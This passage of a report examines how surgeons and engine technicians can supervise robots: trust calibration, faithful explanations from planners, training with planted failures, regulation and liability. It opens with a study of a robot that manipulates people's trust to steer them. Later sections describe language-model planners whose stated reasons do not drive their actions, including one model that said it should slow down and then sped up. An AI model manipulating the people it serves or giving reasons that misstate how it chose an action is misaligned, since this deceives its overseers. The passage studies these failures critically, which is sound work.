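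But the manipulative robot did worse when its assumption about people was wrong. It assumed they would do the opposite of what it advised. When they ignored the advice instead, it scored −809, compared with −711 for a robot that had correctly assumed they would ignore it. The study shows that giving a robot a worthy goal isn't enough to rule out manipulation, but no human took part, so it can't show how often real people do the opposite of what a robot advises.

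One defence of steering people's trust is that it can make them more careful as well as less. Luebbers (2024) proposes in *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* that robots nudge people to accept advice easily when the robot is confident and to think harder when it is not. This is better than always seeking more trust, but it works only if the robot's confidence is accurate, because an overconfident robot would discourage people from questioning its advice when they needed to.

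Another defence is that people often do this to each other. A new surgical assistant does things the usual way for a few months before suggesting a change, and nobody calls that manipulation. But the assistant normally suggests the change openly. A fair test of a robot's strategy is whether it would still work if the surgeon knew about it. Explaining a true reason passes. Waiting until she looks away probably doesn't, because she would look away less often if she knew.

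Even a true explanation can mislead by omission. An explanation that gives only the fewest facts needed to make a plan look best is designed to persuade. It might mention that a route saves four minutes but omit that it passes closer to a nerve, if the software gives little weight to avoiding nerves. A surgeon should therefore be able to ask how else her model differs from the robot's, and especially what the plan makes worse.

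### A planner that works from written rules

To give a person the facts behind a plan, software must store those facts in a form it can retrieve. Ginesi and colleagues did this for their ring-and-peg planner by writing the task in answer set programming, in which a solver searches for a solution using stated facts and logical rules. One rule lets an arm grasp a ring only if the arm is at the ring. Others forbid grasping with a closed gripper, moving a ring off a peg before extracting it, and placing a ring on an occupied peg.

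A camera supplied the current facts, such as which ring was on which peg and which arm could reach it. The solver then searched for the shortest sequence of actions that satisfied every rule and reached the goal. The engineers had not programmed the detour to the grey peg. The solver found it because every shorter sequence broke the rule about occupied pegs, and an observer could trace the detour to that rule and the camera data.

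A separate module compared events with the plan. If a ring fell while an arm was moving it, the module reported "ring fallen", updated the facts and requested a new plan. Planning took about 0.1 to 1.8 seconds, or up to 8.6 seconds when the software also had to choose the nearest ring first.

This kind of planner suits model reconciliation. Each difference between the surgeon's model and the robot's is a separate fact or rule, so software can add the differences to her model one by one and test whether the plan then looks best. But the team did not test whether the explanations helped anyone. The explanations also depended on the camera's reports, which were sometimes wrong because of the small objects and the lighting. The rules covered only the choice of actions, and the robot had learned the exact movements from 15 human demonstrations.

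A planner needs only a few rules to handle rings and pegs. Writing rules for inflamed tissue, unusual anatomy and every way a surgeon responds to them would be far harder, which is a large part of why planners that learn are appealing.

### Do language models give their real reasons?

*Surgical Action Planning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that predicts the next actions in gallbladder operations and gives what the paper calls "interpretable responses". *SAP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for similar planners, gives a model one frame of video and a prompt asking for the next action, backed by evidence. *Surg-R1* (2026) goes further by training a surgical model on 320,000 examples of reasoning. The model describes what is visible, then how the instruments and tissues relate, then what this means for the operation, so that surgeons can check its reasoning against their own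 knowledge.

Checking whether a reason is medically sound is useful, but it doesn't show whether the reason led to the choice. A model could choose to clip a tube because most videos in its training data show a clip at that stage, then write a good anatomical justification. The justification might be true in this case and still not help anyone predict what the model will do with unusual anatomy. In an answer set planner, by contrast, the stated rule is part of the calculation. SRT-H falls in between, because its verbal instructions direct the movements but give only the next step, without a reason for it.

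There seems to be no published test of whether a surgical planner's stated reasons drive its choices. Studies of models that answer questions about surgery give some reason to doubt that they do. *SurgCheck* (2026) kept the picture the same but replaced the name of an instrument in the question, such as "grasper", with "tool". In the failures it shows from one fairly small model, this change alone turned right answers into wrong ones. The model apparently relied more on the word than on the picture, and a surgeon could not have guessed this from its correct answers.

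*SUREON* (2026) found that its model's reasoning errors tended to be generic and plausible. When asked why a surgeon made a movement, the model gave the reason as "maintain orientation within the surgical field", which would fit nearly any dissection. The real reason concerned a specific layer of tissue and how close it was to the skin. In another case, the model identified the purpose of a suction instrument as clearing blood, its usual job, when the surgeon was using it to separate tissue. Surgeons should be suspicious of a reason that would fit almost any operation, even if it is true.

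The closest direct evidence comes from self-driving cars. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the action, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose it. On 200 scenes, they compared two versions of a driving model, one of which had received extra training to improve its path. The path often improved even when the written reasons stayed the same or got worse.

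Researchers checked whether the scene description, justification, decision and path in a model's response were consistent with one another. In about 20,000 scenes from Germany, only 28% of the starting model's responses were fully consistent. Training it only to follow a better path raised this to 43%. Adding a reward for consistency raised it to 61%, but the path error was about 4% larger than with training on the path alone.

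The last test added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The best model recognised the hazard, responded properly and connected the two in only 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for a leading driving model. The difference is about two scenes, which is weak evidence that the new training helps with hazards. The low scores for every model are more informative, although none had trained on artificial pictures. In one scene with a cyclist, a model stated that it should slow down and then sped up.

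Consistency does not prove faithfulness, as Foutter and colleagues stress, because a model can produce its action by one process and a matching reason by another. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a stronger test, which erases from the picture the object cited in a driving model's stated reason. The researchers then rerun the model from the start and check whether its stated reason and path change.

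Researchers could test a surgical planner by erasing from the image the artery it gave as its reason for a detour. If the planner still chose the detour but gave a different reason, the artery probably did not drive the choice. Results are harder to interpret when the written reason is edited instead of the image. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) warns that a medical model may change its answer because it defers to the text it receives, which could make its reasoning look more influential than it is.

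Asking for reasons can also make the answers worse. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that medical models often answered questions about images less accurately when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. If the same happens in surgical planning, a hospital might have to choose between a more accurate planner and one that explains its plans.

A robot can describe its plan accurately and still fail to carry it out. *Do What You Say* (2025) examined robots that write a plan before acting and attributed most of their failures to the part that produces the movements, which did not follow the written plan. A surgeon who approved the written plan would therefore still need to watch the instruments.

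A designer can avoid some of these problems by building the reason for a plan into the control software. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) contrasts language models, which may propose steps that break the rules of the task, with conventional solvers, which return a correct plan or report that none exists. A language model could propose a plan for a solver to check. *RoboAssist* (2026), a planner for a humanoid surgical assistant, keeps its estimate of what the surgical team is doing separate from the robot's own list of tasks. Explicit evidence links the two, and when it changes, the software revises only the later tasks that depend on it. If such a robot stopped preparing an instrument, the surgeon could ask what evidence had changed and check whether it was true.

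## How can a surgeon's or technician's trust be matched to what the robot can do?

In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray had volunteers run a simulated pasteurization plant. The volunteers chose between automatic and manual control by weighing their trust in the machine against their confidence in themselves. A surgeon who misjudges her own skill may therefore choose badly even if she judges the robot perfectly.

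### Trust against self-confidence

The plant had three automatic controllers, and operators could use each one or do its job by hand. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a thesis that Moray supervised, reports four experiments. In the first, a fault affected trust over several trials. In the second, Lee fitted a statistical model that combined each operator's changing trust, changing self-confidence and leaning towards automatic or manual control. It accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. The model also worked in the third experiment, with different faults, and the leanings matched people's general attitudes to automation.

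Trust alone would have explained much less. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists three correlations between trust and use from a 1992 paper by Lee and Moray with 18 participants. All three are slightly negative, from −0.17 to −0.23, so the people who trusted the controllers most were not the ones who used them most. This doesn't contradict Lee's model, because a drop in one operator's trust may explain why she switches to manual control at that moment, while another operator with high trust may work by hand all day because she thinks she is better at it.

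Patton tested the idea again with 155 students, who matched package barcodes while watching for full trucks to dispatch. They tried the job with and without an alert that was right 13 times out of 15, then chose whether to have it on. Students who never turned it on trusted it less and were more confident in themselves than those who did. Patton asked them to rate their trust and confidence after they chose, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify their choice.

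The students' self-confidence was also a poor guide to their performance. When the barcodes were harder to match, the share of trucks they dispatched on time fell from 63% to 57%, but their confidence in dispatching by hand barely fell, from 6.6 to 6.3 out of 10. The novices who supervised the tunnel robot were overconfident in a similar way.

Suppose a robot places 96% of stitches correctly and a surgeon places 94%. She knows the robot's rate exactly but believes her own is 98%, so she sews by hand and does slightly worse than the robot would. She needs to see her own results, not more of the robot's, because her mistake is about her own rate.

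### Why matching the average is not enough

An average can hide whether a person's trust is calibrated. Suppose a robot proposes 100 steps, of which 90 are right. The surgeon accepts 85 of the right steps and 6 of the 10 wrong ones. Her 91% acceptance rate nearly matches the robot's 90% accuracy, but she accepted most of the wrong steps and rejected five right ones.

Two other people could have the same acceptance rate:

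| Person | Right steps accepted, out of 90 | Wrong steps accepted, out of 10 | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nine in ten without looking | 82 | 9 | 91% |
| The surgeon in the example | 85 | 6 | 91% |
| A surgeon who is good at spotting errors | 89 | 2 | 91% |

A hospital has to record separately how often these people accept right steps and how often they accept wrong ones to tell them apart. For the surgeon in the example, the rates are 94% and 60%. Ten errors are too few to measure the second rate well, since 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. This rate gets harder to measure as robots improve. If a robot makes only one error in 100 steps, a hospital would need months of operations to learn whether a particular surgeon notices its errors, but it could find out in an afternoon by planting errors in a simulator.

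An average over different tasks can mislead in the same way. Sanneman and Shah distinguish local trust, which concerns one function of the robot, from global trust in the robot as a whole. Suppose 50 of the 100 steps are on bone and the robot gets 49 right, while the other 50 are on soft tissue and it gets 41 right. If a surgeon divides her checking equally, half of it goes to the bone steps, which contain only one of the ten errors. Global trust is still useful as a starting point when the robot does something she has never seen it do.

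### How to measure trust

Patton cites a 2021 review that found more than 30 measures of trust. Most fall into four groups.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What the person reports, usually after the task | Changes during the task, and differences between functions that nobody asked about |
| Reliance | How often the person accepts advice or leaves the robot in control | The reason, which may be a heavy workload or low self-confidence |
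| Monitoring | How often and how long the person looks at the robot | Other reasons for looking |
| Physiological signals | Heart rate, sweating of the skin or brain activity | What caused the change |

People's trust in automation, as measured by questionnaires, is only weakly related to how much they rely on it. Patton averaged the published correlations between the two and got 0.15, so differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in reliance. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Patton and Wickens (2024) therefore warn in *The relationship of trust and dependence* that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. A hospital that treats frequent use of a robot as proof of trust could be badly wrong.

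Monitoring correlated with trust somewhat more strongly, at −0.31 on average, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. Lee's fourth experiment found the same tendency in the pasteurization plant. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, but the average comes from three correlations in two studies with 41 people in total. Monitoring may also work poorly as a measure in surgery. The console picture shows the instrument and the tissue together, so a surgeon who stares at the needle may distrust the robot or may be studying the wound. An engine inspector who opens the original scan to check the software's measurement leaves a clearer record of monitoring.

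Physiological signals are the hardest to interpret. A surgeon's heart may race because she doubts the robot or because a vessel has started to bleed. In the gallbladder operations with a second screen, the researchers used pupil size and brain activity as signs of workload, and they could not also have used the same readings to measure trust.

Sanneman and Shah recommend using a questionnaire together with a measure of behaviour. These show how much a person trusts and relies on the robot, but finding out whether that trust and reliance are justified also requires a record of which of the robot's steps were correct.

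### What operators ask for

For *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* (2023), Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues asked 13 experienced operators what makes them trust a remote machine. Four worked in nuclear plants, three under water, three in bomb disposal and three in robotic surgery. The researchers scored each requirement by averaging the operators' ratings, with 3 points for essential, 2 for important, 1 for optional and −3 for rejected.

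| Requirement | Average score (maximum 3) |
|---|---|
| Thorough engineering knowledge of what the system can and cannot do | 2.54 |
| Testing in software, then on a physical model, then in real work | 1.85 |
| Several camera views, fixed and movable | 1.77 |
| Warnings that explain the cause and effect of a fault | 1.77 |
| Many hours of practice with few faults | 1.54 |

All three surgeons considered it essential to know the system's limits, but they cared less about the engineering behind them. One said they relied on the company's reputation and on the experts it sent to demonstrate a new system. All three also wanted safety checks from a respected authority. Reputation is a sensible basis for deciding whether to buy a robot, but because it is the same for every stitch, it can't help the surgeon decide which stitches to check. Two of the surgeons asked for a way to compare the robot's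 position according to its software with its actual position, which would be more useful during an operation.

The nuclear operators already trusted their machines more for some tasks than for others. In open space, they were happy to let a robot make programmed movements that a second person had reviewed, but they wanted full control once it touched anything. One operator gave the example of screwing on a nut, where the operator needs to feel at the start whether the threads have crossed.

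These requirements are opinions, and Louca and colleagues did not test whether meeting any of them makes trust more accurate. None of the operators repaired engines, although the people who maintain reactors do comparable work.

### Practice that includes failures

A trainee who practices for many hours with few faults will come to trust the robot but learn little about what a fault looks like. If a robot errs on one step in 100, a trainee who watches 50 steps has a 61% chance of seeing no error (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). She might then conclude that the robot is nearly perfect. Training in how to respond to known failures, which the underwater operators asked for, is a better approach, and a simulator can produce those failures on demand.

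Experiencing a machine's failures is not always enough to change how people use it. The army aviators, for example, used their automated aid about as much when it was less reliable as when it was more reliable. People may need to see why the machine failed and practise responding to the failure.

Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 55 people with no experience of working physically with a robot work with one to fill a shelf. The robot was meant to fail on nine of the 16 objects, for example because a box was too heavy or a shelf was out of reach, and the person had to resolve the failure. People's performance depended on both the kind of failure and how much the robot's spoken message explained. A surgeon who has practised handling a dropped needle may therefore be no better prepared for a misaligned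 scan, so training should cover several kinds of failure. The experiment did not include a group that practised without failures or measure whether people's trust became more accurate.

Planted failures could also cause undertrust. Suppose a trainer plants 20 errors in 100 steps, when the real robot makes one. The trainee gets good practice at recognising errors but may leave thinking they are 20 times as common as they are. This is a realistic worry because Lee found that faults affect trust over several trials. The trainer could tell the trainee the true rate and finish with a long run at that rate. No one seems to have published a test of this kind of practice with surgeons or engine technicians.

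### Showing how sure the robot is

A robot could show its confidence in each step. For the robot in the acceptance example, a display of "90%" on every step would be correct on average but useless, because the surgeon could not use it to find the ten errors.

Suppose instead that the display marks 20 steps as doubtful, including eight of the ten wrong ones. If the surgeon checks those 20 thoroughly and accepts the rest, she misses two errors instead of six. But if the 20 marked steps include only three of the wrong ones and she still accepts the rest, she misses seven, one more than she would without the display.

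Some robots can probably give a useful warning, as the one that pulled tissue into shape did. But that robot stopped and signaled for help, so the test did not show how a surgeon would respond to a confidence level on a screen while the robot kept working.

Surgeons most need such a display when they check the robot's alignment with the patient's body. The 2026 *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* points out that robots typically carry out a plan without independently checking alignment, so an error carries over into the bone unless somebody notices it. One automatic check failed in more than 6% of cases. When researchers showed users an X-ray view for robotic spine surgery with the planned position laid over it, the users could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not reliably enough to depend on. A later study of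 the pelvis had similar results, so telling surgeons to look carefully is a weak safeguard.

Researchers have begun to measure how well a system's estimate of its uncertainty predicts its true alignment error. Another group made a display for brain-tumour surgery that shows how confidence in the alignment varies across the surgical field, and tried it in a virtual operation. The surgeon needs this local information more than a single figure for the whole head. The review gives no figures on whether either approach leads surgeons to accept fewer wrong positions. It also warns that people behave differently when the stakes feel real, so a good result in an office may not carry over to an operating room.

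Surgical researchers could copy the design of an experiment on identifying aircraft. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people decided whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw advice from a human analyst or an AI and could reconsider. The researchers varied whether the adviser was confident and, separately, whether it was right. Confident wrong advice is the important case for surgery, because a display that helps with every other kind of advice could still make confident wrong advice more dangerous.

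### Explanations help some people and mislead others

*Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) argues, based on tests with experts doing real job tasks, that people make better decisions when the AI's output comes with an explanation. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2024), however, tracked people's eye movements and measured how well they detected faults, and concluded that explanations can discourage people from putting effort into their own analysis. People also differed widely.

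*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely too much on AI, and others in which they had the opposite effect. The results may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. Explanations reduced excessive reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. When software outlines a dent on a compressor blade, the inspector can look at the outlined area and measure the dent. But if software reports that a shadow behind the gallbladder is probably the bile duct, the surgeon may have to dissect the tissue to check, and she will be tempted to accept the answer without doing so.

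The acceptance example shows how a researcher could miss both effects. Suppose an explanation leads the surgeon to accept 88 right steps instead of 85, and three wrong ones instead of six. Her overall acceptance is still 91%, so a researcher who measured only acceptance would conclude that the explanation had no effect, although it halved the number of wrong steps the surgeon accepted. If another explanation led her to accept 89 right steps and nine wrong ones, acceptance would rise to 98% and the researcher might conclude that the explanation had helped.

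*Trusting the Tool* also mentions a remedy that doesn't depend on explanations. People rely less on bad advice if they decide for themselves before seeing it. An engine inspector could mark the damage she sees in the borescope video, then switch on the software's marks and compare. This would take longer and be impractical before every stitch, but a surgeon could do it at the few points in an operation where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

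Most of this evidence comes from outside surgery and engine repair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's tendency to over-rely on automation seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable they are. A surgeon who would have to explain a cut duct to the patient may check advice more carefully than a study volunteer does, or she may be too busy to check it that carefully.

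### Inspectors and AI on engine blades

An engine inspector needs two levels of trust in defect-detection software, one for when it flags a blade and one for when it doesn't. In 2021, Aust, Shankland and Pons tested one such system on 60 blades and found a false-negative rate of 17% and a false-positive rate of 46%. If those rates held for 100 blades, ten of them damaged, the software would flag about eight damaged blades and 41 sound ones.

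| | Damaged | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 41 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 49 |

Only about one flag in six would mark real damage. An inspector would soon learn to dismiss the flags, and she would usually be right, but she would also dismiss those on the eight damaged blades that the software had correctly found. She might also relax when she saw no flag, and two damaged blades would then go back into the engine. Newer software is very likely better, but she would still need to know how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses damage.

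An inspector's trust should also depend on the tool. In *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection*, a 3D scanner did better than people but AI software did worse. An inspector who learned to trust the scanner over her own eyes would therefore be wrong to trust the software in the same way.

Companies' descriptions of their software may encourage misplaced trust. AIN's *Pratt & Whitney Adds AI to Borescope Inspections after Latest Purchase* (2026) reports that the software is meant to give faster, more repeatable assessments. Technicians may mistake repeatability for accuracy, even though software can give repeatable results while missing the same faint crack every time.

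A good explanation for an inspector would also have to cover more than what the software detected. Highlighting a scratch, for example, doesn't show whether a scratch of that depth matters in that place. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) describes a project to automate part of the inspection of engine components, where inspectors decide whether a part is fit for service. Their criteria depend on the context and come from procedures, domain rules and their own experience.

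Aust and colleagues measured the software's errors but not how inspectors responded to them. No one seems to have published how often engine inspectors accept wrong advice from AI. The closest substitute is the study of visual quality control, which found that explanations can reduce people's own effort.

### Extending the robot's role in stages

The operators whom Louca and colleagues interviewed wanted to try a new system first in simulation, then on a physical model, and then in real work. Each stage carries more risk but gives more realistic evidence of what the robot can do. A robot can do much worse on a physical model than in simulation, as happened with the AI that steered a wire towards the brain, so people should reassess their trust at each stage.

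A stage also has to be long enough to show how reliable the robot is. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1%, a hospital would need about 300 steps of the same kind in a row without a failure. The steps have to be of the same kind because 300 good cuts in bone would justify almost no extra trust in the robot's work on bowel.

The order in which people encounter a robot's abilities can affect their trust in it, even when the robot stays the same. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) had 25 people deal with a simulated emergency on an oil rig, with a robot assistant directing other robots. Each person chose which robots to send in one session and only approved the assistant's proposals in the other. People who began by approving proposals later expected the assistant to make errors 10% of the time, compared with 20% for those who began by choosing. This was a single significant result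 from a 14-item questionnaire, so it may be due to chance. In Patton's experiment, the students who first did the job by hand were more likely to turn on the alert afterwards.

These two results are hard to combine into a rule about order, because one concerns expected errors and the other concerns use. But both groups in the oil-rig study worked with the same assistant, so at least one group must have been wrong about its error rate. Neither experiment compared people's opinions with the machine's real performance, as a training programme would have to.

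Trainers should not assume that trust develops in a fixed order. An influential 1996 study reported that operators' trust rests first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with students and a simulated pasteurization plant, and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

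A safer plan is to test the person as well as the robot before giving the robot more to do. Before a robot moves from tying knots to placing stitches, the surgeon would supervise it as it stitched a phantom, with some errors planted in its work, and the hospital would record how many wrong stitches she accepted and how many good ones she rejected. If the robot did well but she missed most of the planted errors, she would need more practice before the robot took on the new task. After a major software update, both should go back a stage, because her experience is with the old version.

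## Who may delegate a decision to the robot, and who answers for the result?

Even if a hospital is satisfied that a surgeon can supervise a robot, it can use the robot only as the law allows. If the robot injures someone, a court may have to decide who was at fault. For the most part, medical regulators approve the machine and leave the surgeon to decide how to use it. Aviation regulators also control how technicians carry out each repair and require a named person to sign for it.

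### What US clearance leaves to the surgeon

The FDA decides which surgical devices a company may sell and for what purpose. It does not license surgeons or tell them which steps of an operation to delegate. If the FDA cleared a stitching robot, a surgeon could let it place all, some or none of the stitches, subject to her hospital's rules and the standard of care a court would expect.

Khanna and colleagues note that the FDA put most of the surgical robots it licensed in the past decade in its moderate-risk class. Companies bring many devices in that class to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a device with AI can qualify by comparison with one without it, provided that both have the same intended use and the AI does not raise different questions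 of safety or effectiveness. Khanna and colleagues suggest that more autonomous robots may belong in the high-risk class, which requires stricter evaluation before sale. A robot that chooses its own next step seems a clear candidate, since the older device it would be compared with never made that choice.

The draft guidance would also help a hospital see what it is delegating. It recommends that companies describe how much the device automates compared with current practice, what training its users need, and how they will use its output in their decisions. But the recommendations are not binding, and the FDA still listed the document as a draft in July 2026. The FDA put the final version on its B-list of guidance to publish if resources allow.

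Under the FDA's final guidance on software updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can describe planned changes to its AI software in advance and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, make them without a new application. This speeds up improvements, but a hospital that wants its surgeons to practise again after a major update would first have to notice the update.

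### The European duty of human oversight

The EU AI Act deals more directly with the person who supervises. Its rule on oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults
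- stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not forbid delegation or require a person to approve every movement. A surgeon could let a robot set a row of stitches if she could follow what it was doing and stop it. The article sets no minimum time for her to react, although oversight can hardly be effective if the harm happens before she can respond. With exceptions for policing and border control, the Act requires two people to confirm an identification by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for a surgical robot's plan.

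Makers of surgical robots do not yet have to comply with the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these rules start to apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, on 2 August 2028. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the start by a year.

The same law may change how the oversight duty applies to surgery. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit some of the Act's requirements because product law already protects people at least as well. It may limit Article 14, which sets the oversight duty. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make medical-device law the main framework for the products it covers. Surgeons may therefore get much of their protection from device rules that the EU has not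 yet settled.

The amended Act also narrows what counts as a safety component. AI that a product uses only for convenience or user assistance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An automatic camera that could swing away while the surgeon was cutting near an artery would therefore seem to qualify, even if the company described it as a convenience.

### Signing for an engine repair

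Under European maintenance rules, technicians must follow approved data, which for a compressor blade specify how much damage they may grind out and what shape the cut must have. If the damage exceeds those limits, nobody at the engine may authorize a deeper cut. The repair needs newly approved data, or the blade has to come out.

After the work, a certifying engineer signs a certificate of release to service on behalf of the maintenance organisation. The signature confirms that the organisation did the work properly and knows of no fault that would endanger the flight. An engineer who certifies work on an aircraft normally holds a personal licence, while the organisation authorises its own staff to certify work on separate parts in a workshop.

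Suppose the approved data allow a cut up to 1 mm deep in an engine blade. The engineer can accept a 0.9 mm cut by the robot that meets the other limits, whether a person or the robot guided the tool, but she cannot accept a 1.1 mm cut, even if the blade looks sound to her. A surgeon has no comparable limit for most of what she does. If the bowel looks thin where she meant to put a stitch, she can move the stitch, change her technique or abandon the plan without asking anyone.

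The aviation system makes it fairly easy for a technician to delegate movement to the robot, because a measurement can show whether the robot did the job. Delegating judgement is much harder, because the technician herself has little freedom to depart from the approved repair. A surgeon, by contrast, can start delegating as soon as she has a suitable device and can change her mind halfway through, but it may be hard to establish afterwards whether the delegation was reasonable.

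An engineer's signature is also only as reliable as the measurement it is based on. The boreblending robot measures its own cut, so if its camera were out of calibration, the same error could put the cut in the wrong place and make it look right on the screen. An engineer who signs from another country would be safer with a measurement from a second instrument.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own scale for how a person and an AI system divide decisions, set out most fully in a 2024 concept paper. The scale could apply to maintenance as well as to flying.

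| EASA level | Division between person and AI |
|---|---|
| 1A | AI supplies or improves information |
| 1B | AI helps the person choose a decision or action |
| 2A, cooperation | AI carries out actions that the person directs |
| 2B, collaboration | AI and person work towards a shared goal, and AI can decide and act under supervision |
| 3A | AI decides and acts, and the person can override it |
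| 3B | AI decides and acts, and the person cannot override it |

EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming". Software that highlights cracks in borescope video would be Level 1, with the inspector making the final decision. The boreblending robot would resemble Level 2A if AI planned its path, because the specialist marks the damage and orders the cut. The concept paper's guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2 and is not binding.

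Article 14 does not apply directly to AI that aviation law covers. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that aviation keeps its own regulators and approval procedures, but that the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. A grinding robot is a tool, not part of the aircraft, so it would probably also come under EU machinery law. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

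### Injury reports and two lawsuits

The best-documented dispute over AI in surgery concerns TruDi, a navigation system rather than a robot. It shows a surgeon where her instrument is inside a patient's nose and sinuses, close to the base of the skull and the arteries that supply the brain. In 2021 the company Acclarent announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a short path between two points the surgeon chooses, but she still moves the instrument herself.

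A Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared the reports the FDA received before and after AI was added to the system. In about three years without AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved the system giving the wrong position for an instrument.

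These figures do not show that AI made the device more dangerous. Reports arrived roughly nine times as often after the change, but the rate per operation would be the same if surgeons were also using the device nine times as often. The FDA warns that such reports are often incomplete, may count the same incident more than once, and cannot establish the cause. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that no credible evidence linked the system or its AI to any injury.

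Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph alleges that TruDi misdirected her surgeon in June 2022 and that this led to an injury to a carotid artery, one of the main arteries to the brain. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the artery. Donna Fernihough makes a similar claim about an operation in May 2023. She also alleges that Acclarent added AI partly as a marketing tool and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

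Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and argues that it only distributed the system and did not design or manufacture it. Reuters could not verify the claims, partly because a court order protects the supporting documents. The same surgeon, who had been a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, which makes it harder to separate any effect of the device from how he used it.

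No court appears to have decided what caused either injury. On 21 September 2026 a Texas appeals court refused a petition from Acclarent about redacted parts of documents in one of the lawsuits. Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic-language article *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* stresses that this ruling concerned access to evidence and was not a finding against the company. Access still matters because only the company's records can show how it tested the software and what it knew about the errors.

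Beyond TruDi, Reuters found at least 1,401 FDA reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of AI products. Only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Recalls are a stronger sign of trouble. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. That is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Most of these products are not surgical robots, so the figure is a reason for caution about new AI devices in general.

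### Should the supervising person take the blame?

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review by surgeons and engineers, describes the surgeon, or in some situations the anaesthetist, as ultimately responsible for the patient's safety. There are good reasons to keep it that way. The surgeon chose to delegate, knows the patient and can refuse to use the robot. If she expects to answer for the result, she has a reason to keep watching. The patient also has one person to question, instead of several companies that blame each other. The review warns that a team may become unsure who is in charge when an AI model makes decisions.

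The opposing argument is that a person can be assigned to supervise a robot without being able to control it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose a robot will reach an artery in two seconds and the surgeon needs six to understand the problem and take over. Holding her responsible would not make her fast enough to stop the robot, and it may leave the software fault in place for the next patient.

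Shared control makes it even harder to decide who answers for the result. In the earlier example, weighted blending combined two safe paths into one that hit a vessel. The harm came from the formula, which the surgeon did not write and may not have known about.

One argument for holding the surgeon responsible is that she should never delegate a task she cannot supervise. This is fair if she knew the robot's limits or could have found them out, but much less fair if the company withheld an error rate or the hospital gave her too much other work to watch the robot. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, a doctor who supervises needs to understand the tool's limits and have the time and authority to reject its advice. The surgeon still has to check the tool's work, but making the final decision does not make her solely responsible for every earlier fault.

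It would be sensible to hold each party responsible for what it could have prevented. The surgeon would answer for the choice to delegate and for errors she had a real chance to notice and stop. The manufacturer would answer for defects and for what it told users about the robot's limits. The hospital would answer for training, staffing and checking that the robot suited its patients. In engine repair, the certificate already makes the organisation responsible, as well as the person who signs it.

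When several parties share liability, each can blame another, as Acclarent did when it argued that it was only the distributor. The law can reduce this problem by letting the injured patient claim the full amount from any party at fault and leaving the parties to divide the cost. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, also treats software as a product. This lets a patient claim against the maker of defective software without proving that the maker was careless, but the patient must still prove the defect and the harm it caused.

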